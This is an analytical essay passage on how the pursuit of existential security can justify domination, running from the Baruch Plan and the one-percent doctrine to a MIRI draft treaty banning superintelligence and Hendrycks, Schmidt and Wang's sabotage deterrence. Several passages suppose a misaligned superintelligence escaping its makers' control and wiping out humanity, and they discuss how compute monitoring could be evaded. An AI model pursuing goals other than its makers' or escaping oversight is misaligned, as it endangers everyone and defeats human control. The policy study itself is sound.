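The fear of permanent tyranny can become a reason to seize control. Forethought thinks very rapid progress in AI might give one country extreme dominance over all others, so that whoever took over that country could then control the world. A government that believes this may decide that the safest course is to take control of the world before someone worse does.

Suppose two governments each think that their own control of the world would carry a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny and that their rival's would carry 20 per cent. Each also thinks that if it holds back, the rival has an even chance of taking control. Holding back then seems to carry a 10 per cent risk and moving first only 2 per cent, so both try to move first, and both could honestly say that they were minimizing existential risk. An outsider who thought each government as dangerous as its rival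 believes it to be would put the risk at 20 per cent whichever won, and would want neither to try.

Bostrom makes a more careful argument of this kind for building surveillance in advance, despite the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks a well-intentioned project, started in relative calm, might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse project that frightened governments would otherwise start in a crisis.

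Whether building early lowers the risk of tyranny depends on how likely a crisis is. If a careful system carries a 0.5 per cent chance per century of becoming a permanent tyranny, and a hasty one built in a crisis would carry 5 per cent, building early lowers the risk only if the chance of a crisis is above 10 per cent per century. This assumes that the careful system's safeguards stay in place. If a crisis had an even chance of making the government remove them, leaving a system as dangerous as the hasty one, the threshold would rise to about 18 per cent.

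The people who build the system will also have successors. Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, objects that even if an occasional wise leader holds this much power, it always passes to someone else, and that nobody regulates the regulators. He also calls the state the greatest existential threat because states hold all the records for mass killing. Those records are not evidence that a state could end humanity, but his point about successors is strong. If a new government takes office every four years, each can have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of turning the system into a permanent tyranny for the risk to stay at 0.5 per cent per century. Few countries could guarantee that for their next 25 governments.

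Bostrom adds that the ability to stop attacks that would devastate civilization might be worth even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism. In the toy model this is correct up to c = 0.41. Forethought makes a similar exception when it advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development in a single project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". A government that wanted such a project would probably judge for itself whether it was necessary.

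## Whose security is it, and who is made less secure?

A government that judges for itself when more control is necessary also judges for people who never agreed to it, many of them abroad. Kissinger's maxim was about such people, whom one power makes unsafe in order to be safe itself. Defenders of near-zero targets reply that existential security belongs to everyone. Human extinction would kill the citizens of every country, so whoever prevents it protects them all, and protecting one person takes no protection away from another. On this view, the aim by definition cannot be absolute security for one power at the expense of others.

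The reply is right about the result but doesn't consider how it is achieved. Humanity has no government, army or laboratories, so particular states or groups have to act for it, and the tools they use can also threaten people. This is true even of defence against asteroids, which seems to make no one less secure. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out that a state able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one towards Earth.

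Protection also burdens some people more than others. Suppose a strong state could halve a 1 per cent existential risk by inspecting every laboratory in the world and keeping an arsenal to punish anyone who resisted. A weaker state might believe that this would raise its risk of being invaded by the strong state by 3 percentage points. Its citizens could reasonably refuse to accept that increase in return for a half-point reduction in the risk of extinction, even if humanity as a whole would be safer.

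### Who can speak for humanity?

Sears's framework for existential security draws on securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed in the 1990s. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when somebody with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something people value, and the audience accepts this. Exceptional measures that people would normally reject then become legitimate. The declaration can matter more than the number of deaths. In 2001, about 42,000 people died on American roads and about 3,000 in the attacks of 11 September, but only the attacks led to wars and new surveillance powers.

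National security is about protecting the state. Sears focused on protecting humankind instead, and warned that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make them worse. For example, a state that fears nuclear war may build more nuclear weapons, believing they make it safer, and so increase the danger for everyone else.

In his doctoral thesis, whose abstract is in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. No world body has the authority to declare a threat on humanity's behalf, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders face two competing descriptions of a dangerous technology, as a threat to everyone that calls for common restraint and as a source of national power that a rival must not get first. Sears thought the national description prevails when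 fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger. Which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, who influences policy at home, and what leaders believe about the threat. He studied attempts to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946, the treaty banning biological weapons, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

Sears also proposed redefining a great power as a state whose own capabilities could threaten humanity's existence. Of the eight leading states he assessed, only China, Russia and the United States qualified. On this definition, the states that would have to protect humanity are the ones that most endanger it.

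Sears therefore concedes a good deal to the objection. He does not assume that humanity can act, and he explains why the states that act for it usually put themselves first. He also had doubts about the word "humanity". His colleague Haydn Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, quotes him asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work had obscured differences between communities. Sears thought a global priority needed a truly global discussion.

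### Interests posing as humanity's

Hobson and Corry think Sears underestimated how much of national security the new framework would bring with it. Wæver and his colleagues had described security as they saw it in the Cold War, with a sovereign state, an enemy and emergency powers. If people apply the same approach to the whole planet, whoever decides what counts as humanity and how to protect it gains enormous power. Hobson and Corry fear that this approach would serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity", and that a global security elite would carry it out within the existing hierarchy of states. They add that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilization.

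Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks like threats. A threat is usually near and has a traceable cause, such as an army at the border, and it ends if the army goes home. A risk is a set of conditions that might lead to harm one day, and those conditions never entirely disappear. They call the resulting politics "total risk-security" and think it could spread into everything. This resembles the problem of a target that nobody can prove they have met, but they attribute it to the idea of risk rather than to the target number.

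Their criticism applies most strongly to emergency measures. Governments reduce many risks without such measures, for example by inspecting restaurants or requiring smoke alarms, and air filters and asteroid surveys don't need them either. The danger of total risk-security therefore comes more from treating existential risk as an emergency that suspends ordinary politics than from trying to reduce it.

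Hobson and Corry's suspicion of anyone who claims to speak for humanity also has a drawback, because the present arrangement isn't neutral. A large war between two nuclear powers could ruin harvests in countries that had no part in it. Those countries are already insecure, and nobody asked for their consent. If no one may speak for humanity, the decisions stay with governments that represent only themselves.

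*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's thesis, examines how such an arrangement lasts. Its author explains in a forum post, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive when they happen. People alive today get most of the benefit, while other countries and later generations bear most of the expected harm. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, each leader who holds office for four years faces a risk of about 2 per cent, which may seem tolerable, but the risk over 200 years is 63 per cent.

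Voters do little to correct this. According to the same post, surveys find that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, yet most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. They see it as a problem for the distant future or one they can do nothing about. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also connect these failures with ideas about time, since a warning of extinction implies that humanity's time could run out.

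### Who chooses the risks?

The critics discussed so far worry about strong states. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, revised from a 2021 paper), Cremer and Kemp worry as much about who defines the danger. They argue that the field grew out of what they call a techno-utopian approach, whose values few people share. Under Bostrom's definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

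They find a similar problem in Ord's plan, in which humanity first reaches existential security and then reflects at length on what its potential is. Nobody can identify the risks to that potential without some view of what it is, so somebody has to choose between conflicting values before the reflection starts. At present, a small group of scholars and their funders makes that choice, mostly in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area.

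Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone agrees extinction would be bad, and they suggest studying it separately from the ethics of different futures. A target limited to extinction would avoid much of the dispute, but it would no longer cover permanent tyranny. People with a near-zero target would then lose the best reason their own goal gives them to limit control. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with the dystopias that most moral views reject, which seems a sensible compromise.

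Cremer and Kemp's other main concern is the "Stomp Reflex", the tendency of governments to use a danger to justify emergency powers that they then keep. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, and its provisions still broadly underpin American surveillance. Nuclear weapons had already given the president the ability to start a nuclear war alone, and had greatly increased secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where there were more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation may not be causal, since badly run countries may have more of both. Cremer and Kemp add that the powerful states, armies and technology firms that create most of the danger usually control the surveillance too.

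Cremer and Kemp sometimes go too far, as when they call the High-tech Panopticon Bostrom's "preferred solution", but their remedy does not depend on that. They want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies for reducing risk before governments adopt them. Citizens would be unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a splendid future, and democracies have a good record of preventing famines. This remedy works better inside countries than between them. Polls in March 2003 found that about 70 per cent of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq, and Iraqis had no vote. An assembly would protect foreigners from a powerful state only if they had seats in it and the state accepted its decisions.

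### The Baruch Plan

The United States made the most serious attempt so far to put an existential danger under common control while it was the only country with atomic bombs. In 1946 American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, the advisers deliberately left enforcement out of their report to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

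Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, kept most of their plan but added "immediate and certain" penalties for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, which had about nine bombs, would give them up only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and control would come afterwards. The Soviet Union also rejected an independent authority and wanted the Security Council, where it had a veto, to make all final decisions. According to a July 1946 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the Americans replied that controls would be useless if the state that broke them could veto their enforcement.

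Both sides had a point about the veto. A treaty that any great power can break without punishment offers little protection, but without a veto, a majority friendly to the United States could have authorized action against the Soviet Union. The order of steps mattered even more. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have had bombs and the knowledge to make them, while the Soviets would have stopped their own work and shown foreign inspectors where their mines and factories were. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that the plan put off everything essential by making the elimination of the bomb depend on a series of slow and difficult conditions. The United States would probably not have accepted the same plan if only the Soviet Union had had the bomb.

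On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The *New York Herald Tribune*, whose report of the vote is included in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, already expected Gromyko to oppose the plan in the Security Council. The plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

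Fairer terms might not have prevented this. The historian David Holloway writes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. According to the introduction to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

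The episode is therefore better evidence of how such a proposal looks to the other side than of what would have worked. Baruch sincerely described his plan as a way to save the world, but the government he most needed to persuade saw it as a way for Americans to keep their monopoly as long as they wanted.

### Russell's ultimatum

Lewis-Jones lists the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the "nuclear realists", thinkers who saw early on that nations could no longer make themselves secure separately. In the mid-1940s Russell concluded that sovereign states with atomic bombs would sooner or later destroy civilization, and that the only way to prevent this was a world government with a monopoly of major weapons. He thought the United States would have to lead its creation while it was still the only atomic power.

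In October 1945 Russell wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join after having time to consider, war against it would be justified. A year later, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he recommended putting pressure on the Soviet Union even at the risk of war. He expected it to give way, and argued that if it stayed outside, war would come anyway and be worse. His proposal differed from a call for an immediate attack because it was conditional, but the condition required the Soviet Union to give up its independence to a government its rival had founded.

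Such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that Stalin would have yielded and a 10 per cent chance of a war that would have killed millions, many of them in a country that had just lost about 27 million people fighting Germany. Russell thought the risk worth taking because he was sure that the alternative was a later, worse war. Nobody could have known this. No such war has happened in the eight decades since, though he set no deadline for his prediction and the danger remains.

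Newspapers reported a speech Russell gave in 1948 as a call for atomic war on the Soviet Union. No government adopted his idea, and once the Soviet Union had its own bomb, threatening war would have been suicidal. Russell changed his approach, and in 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto asking all governments to find peaceful ways of settling their disputes. Its signatories included a leading French communist, and it led to conferences that brought together scientists from both blocs, who later helped prepare the ground for treaties on nuclear testing and missiles.

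In 1946 Russell wanted peace and the survival of the species, not an American victory, and he disliked much about American policy. His motives would hardly have mattered to the Soviet Union, which would still have faced the neutralization that Kissinger thought a revolutionary power demands of its opponents.

Cremer and Kemp point to a similar idea in Bostrom's early work. Bostrom imagined a state developing nanobots that could destroy the biosphere, outside any international regulation. He wrote that the decision to go ahead would have to count as "an act of aggression", which could justify a pre-emptive strike. He did not think anyone should launch such a strike lightly, and the danger in his example is extreme. The difficulty is who gets to decide that a particular laboratory poses that kind of danger.

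### One chance in a hundred

After the attacks of 2001, the United States had to make that kind of judgement with very little evidence. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes how the CIA told Vice-President Dick Cheney in November 2001 that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty in terms of our response", regardless of analysis or the weight of evidence.

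It is reasonable to think that a government should act on small chances of enormous harm, but weighing a small chance differs from treating it as a certainty. A 1 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. A government that weighs the chance should not adopt a response that it expects to kill more than 1,000 people. If it treats the attack as certain, it could accept a response that killed almost 100,000. If it acts on a hundred separate suspicions of this strength, it will be wrong about 99 of them on average.

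The doctrine is even worse when more than one state follows it. If two rivals each see a 1 per cent chance that the other will attack, and both treat it as a certainty, both have a reason to strike first, and an unlikely war becomes almost inevitable. The doctrine is therefore absolute in distribution, because it makes one state safer only when others don't follow it.

Other governments did not hear Cheney's remark, but they could read the National Security Strategy of September 2002, which claimed a right for the United States to act against threats before it knew when or where an attack would come. Six months later it invaded Iraq. Suskind presents the doctrine as a guiding idea of the period, though the Bush administration also had other motives for the war. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stocks of banned weapons, but American officials took Iraq's incomplete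 cooperation as a sign that it was hiding something. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had no such stocks, and that Saddam Hussein had been vague about this partly because he feared Iran and wanted to deter it.

France, Germany and Russia opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That April, North Korea announced that the war showed inspections could not protect a country and only a powerful deterrent could. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its nuclear programme began long before the invasion, so the invasion was at most one cause. Supporters of the war can point to Libya, which gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

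Advocates of near-zero targets usually multiply the harm of a catastrophe by its probability, rather than treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty. If they count every future life, however, the two methods give nearly the same advice, because even 1 per cent of Bostrom's 10^16 lives would outweigh the harm of any war fought today. Limits on sacrifice matter even more when the people making the sacrifice live in another country.

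### Dangers that states reduced together

States have sometimes reduced a common danger without putting one state in charge of protecting the others. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Every country in the United Nations has since joined. The world has phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the Earth by about 2040.

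The protocol required the largest producers, including the United States, to cut first, and gave developing countries ten extra years and a fund to help them comply. Since 1990 the members have been able to tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both richer and developing countries. The committee that runs the fund has seven members from each group. The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by barring members from trading in the chemicals with them. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members negotiated a new timetable and foreign donors paid to close the factories. Production ended about five years later.

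Verification was also mild and did not require searching homes. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, and in 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one banned chemical. Researchers traced much of this pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

The ozone layer was an easy case, though. Manufacturers found affordable substitutes, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and no army depended on them. Limits on weapons are a harder test. Cremer and Kemp mention the 1976 convention against hostile environmental modification, which followed American attempts to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War. The convention seems to have curtailed further research, but weather weapons may not have had much military value.

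Belfield offers a better example, the control of missile defences. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which Kissinger helped to negotiate as President Nixon's national security adviser, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defences against each other's missiles. Each would remain vulnerable, so neither had to fear that the other could strike first and then block the retaliation. Each could check on the other by satellite. The two countries were choosing relative security, and therefore relative insecurity, on equal terms. The treaty removed one reason for a war, but both countries went on adding warheads for another decade or more.

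Mutual limits can fail if a party cheats. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. Sears counted it as a success, but Belfield points out that the Soviet Union broke it by launching the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Smallpox eradication made everyone safer from the disease but more exposed to any state that still had the virus. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, the United States became a major supporter, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. In the final stages, vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force. Countries then stopped routine vaccination, which left most people born since without protection. The two superpowers kept samples of the virus, and the Soviet Union secretly made some of it into a weapon.

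### What makes a protector frightening

The table compares the episodes on three points.

| Episode | Who decided | Did the limits bind the enforcer? | What happened, or would have happened, to those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A UN majority, but the United States on when to disarm | Only at the end | Punishment that no state could veto |
| Russell's proposal | The United States and its allies | Not until a world government existed | War, if threats failed |
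| One percent doctrine | The United States | No | Invasion, in the case of Iraq |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Both superpowers | Yes, equally | Either could leave |
| Montreal Protocol | Richer and developing countries together | Yes, and the richest first | Limits on trade, and help for those who fell behind |

The size of the danger does not explain the differences, since nuclear war was the danger in three of the five cases and the parties in one of those found terms that each could accept. Lewis-Jones distinguishes security against a rival from security with one. The second idea, known as common security, dates from an international commission in 1982. He also thinks existential security will succeed only if states see it as serving their own national security. The missile treaty and the ozone agreement met this condition, because each government could see what it gained and watch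 the others accept the same rules.

Equal limits are a problem for anyone with a near-zero target, because states can abandon them. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, and nobody could stop it. If an agreement has a 2 per cent chance of ending in any year, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. A dominant power could make its rules last longer, which helps to explain why Bostrom mentions one as theoretically sufficient. But other states would have no protection if that power changed its mind, and they would know this from the start.

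Not every refusal is innocent, as Bostrom's example of a "delinquent" state shows. But other states would need to find out what such a state was refusing. A government that rejects any limit on the technology is a danger to others, while one that rejects inspection by its main enemy may only be afraid. It might accept the same limits under a different inspector, or if its enemy accepted them at the same time. Baruch and Gromyko never got as far as testing this, and Stalin might well have refused. Unless a protector offers such terms, other states cannot tell whether it wants to remove the danger or to be the only state with the dangerous technology.

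## What do proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe demand?

In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to forbid superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think present methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would plausibly wipe humanity out. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that no government should accept even that. Ten per cent is the whole risk budget in Ord's example, so if the estimate is right, anyone with a near-zero target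 has to agree that the risk is unacceptable.

### A treaty against superintelligence

Companies train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and more operations generally produce a more capable system. The treaty would therefore ban new training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, anywhere in the world, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing AI systems, but could do only limited further training on them.

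Members would also have to find AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure how much power the chips draw, and rerun some of the work to check the operator's description of it. If they could not verify what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off. The chip limit would make the training limits harder to evade, because 16 H100s need about a week to carry out 10^22 operations and two years to carry out 10^24.

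These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to get more capable AI from less computing. So members would also ban or monitor research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, allows it to be trained with far less computing or on scattered machines, or improves AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose work is close to what is banned. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the research depends on few people. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, though millions of people have basic AI skills.

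An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. The restrictions would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting them, such as years of success by researchers in making AI pursue the intended goals, and a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Humanity could conceivably meet these conditions, whereas nobody could prove that the risk was below 1 in 95 million. But either member of the Council could block the decision, so the restrictions would last until even the more fearful one was satisfied.

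### States that refuse

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that, unlike an ordinary arms control treaty, would also constrain states that don't join it, because they think the creation of a superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Members could not sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. If there were credible evidence that any state was trying to build a superintelligence, a member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. It would normally try sanctions and the UN Security Council first. After that it could hack the project, seize chips or destroy data centres by military force.

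The draft allows force only as a last resort, requires it to be proportionate, and forbids using it to take territory or change a government. An attacker has to announce the conditions under which it would stop, though it may delay the announcement for security reasons. In return, the other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression.

But suppose a country that never joined the treaty trains a model with 3 × 10^24 operations to help its doctors. The draft counts any unauthorized run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a member could claim the right to bomb the data centre. The Council would review the attack only afterwards, and since it decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a verdict against itself. A state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment,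 and other states may still attack it if it later tries to build a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues point out that states already do this, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They argue that an explicit threat deters better than an unspoken one and is harder to abuse. This is a fair argument for writing the rule down, but it gives weak states little reason to trust the states that would enforce it. The United States and China would accept the same limits from the start. The Baruch Plan never offered that, but every other country would still face penalties it could not veto.

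The treaty's proponents also reply to the objection that it would help authoritarian governments. They concede that officials could abuse centralized chips and lists of researchers, but think the present course is worse. If somebody managed to control the first superintelligence, one to ten people might hold that power, perhaps permanently. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, governments would get the new powers at once and the benefit would come much later.

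### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, had already objected to pauses in AI development in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that armed forces want the abilities a pause would forbid, and that states would break their promises without verification and the threat of force. The MIRI draft includes both, so it is hard to call it weak on enforcement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage can largely deter dangerous AI projects without a long negotiation.

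Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state tries to build superintelligence first, its rivals will try to stop it, because their survival is at risk either way. If the state loses control of the superintelligence, everybody is in danger. If it keeps control, it might be able to disarm the others or dictate terms to them. The rivals could start by spying on the project, then secretly tamper with its training runs, then openly attack its data centres and power stations with cyberweapons, and finally fire missiles. Since sabotage is fairly easy and data centres are hard to protect, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state can expect to finish such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

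Kissinger argued that one power's absolute security means absolute insecurity for all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar argument about a monopoly on superintelligence, which would threaten every rival even if the state that held it made no mistakes. They therefore want no state to have absolute security. Under their proposal, states would agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each could wreck the others' most dangerous projects. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly kept the Soviet Union and the United States exposed to each other's missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues also want the data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

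*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this depends on sabotage staying easy. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. But the obvious response to a threat of hacking is better security, which AI companies need anyway to keep out thieves and terrorists.

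States may also struggle to tell which projects warrant an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", so the most nervous rival decides whether an attack happens. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one and attacking it. The chance that at least one attacks is then 34 per cent. Inspections would reduce such mistakes, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site and report only whether it breaks the rules.

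They say they are describing incentives that states already have, not advocating attacks. They do not want the stand-off to last for decades, and hope it will give way to a slow, jointly supervised development of superintelligence, with a risk tolerance near three in a million. They say the physicist Arthur Compton set that threshold for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The threshold is about 285 times the risk that the billion-year target allows for a whole century, so the level of safety they aim for is not absolute, but the risk they would accept is tiny compared with the 10 per cent that worries Scher and colleagues.

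### How long could the monitoring stay narrow?

Both proposals need far less surveillance than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, because nobody can train a leading AI system at home. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of those chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 AI chips is easy to find because of its size and power use, and one with 10,000 is probably easy to find too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does monitoring on this scale, watching more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, and ordinary people hardly notice.

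The monitoring might have to widen, however, because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues assume that it falls threefold each year. At that rate, a fixed limit would be about 240 times too high after five years. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. One calculation in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rate above that range.

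The table shows how these rates would affect a limit of 16 H100s. The last column gives the time until a single powerful gaming card, about a twelfth as fast as an H100, could do what 16 H100s can do now.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit out of date after five years by a factor of | Time until one gaming card matches 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 32 | 7.6 years |
| 3× | 243 | 4.8 years |
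| 10× | 100,000 | 2.3 years |
| 50× | 310 million | 1.3 years |

These figures are based on research continuing as usual, which the treaty's research ban is meant to prevent. If the ban slowed progress to tenfold per decade, the gaming card would take about 23 years to catch up. Restricting a few thousand researchers would thus spare everyone else from having their computers inspected. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. But they also want to be ready for a halt of several decades, and over that time the limits might stop working without such monitoring.

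Someone with a few hidden chips may gain less from this progress than the headline rates imply. Epoch AI suggests that much of the progress has come from better training data, and much from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, a newer design needed about 6 times less computing than an older one in a small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. But a small model can learn from a larger one with little computing, and the treaty would leave today's large models in use.

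Monitoring could also widen to cover how people use existing AI systems. The draft concentrates on the training of new systems, since in August 2025 the existing ones did not clearly seem able to help much in creating a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use it, which would be more invasive. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Burnham is right, inspectors may soon need to know what people are using the chips for.

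In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could help terrorists kill millions of people, but that an overreaction to this danger could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He lists mass surveillance with AI among the tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens.

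Amodei's rule would presumably allow inspectors in a data centre and forbid cameras in homes. It is less clear about cases in between, such as officials keeping a record of where every AI researcher works. It also leaves open what a democracy should do if the narrow measures stop working. Amodei also has a stake in the question, since the MIRI treaty would stop his company from training more capable systems.

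### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed on much less than either proposal asks for. At a White House summit on 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping urged the United States to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two countries had just held talks on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). The leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and China's account of the summit, summarized in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), adds that the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

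Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Just before the summit, the United States had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

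On 30 November Burnham called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and wants its members, which include the United States and China, to adopt a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The British government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

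Scher and colleagues would probably recognise some of this. They describe how governments might reach the treaty they propose in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, and they recommend hotlines between the two governments. Limits on training runs would come much later.

But a promise to keep humans in control does not specify which humans. A country could keep that promise and still use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to dominate the world, which Hendrycks and colleagues think its rivals would go to great lengths to prevent. The declarations of 2026 therefore deal with AI that escapes its makers' control, and barely address the fear that one state will use AI to make all the others insecure.

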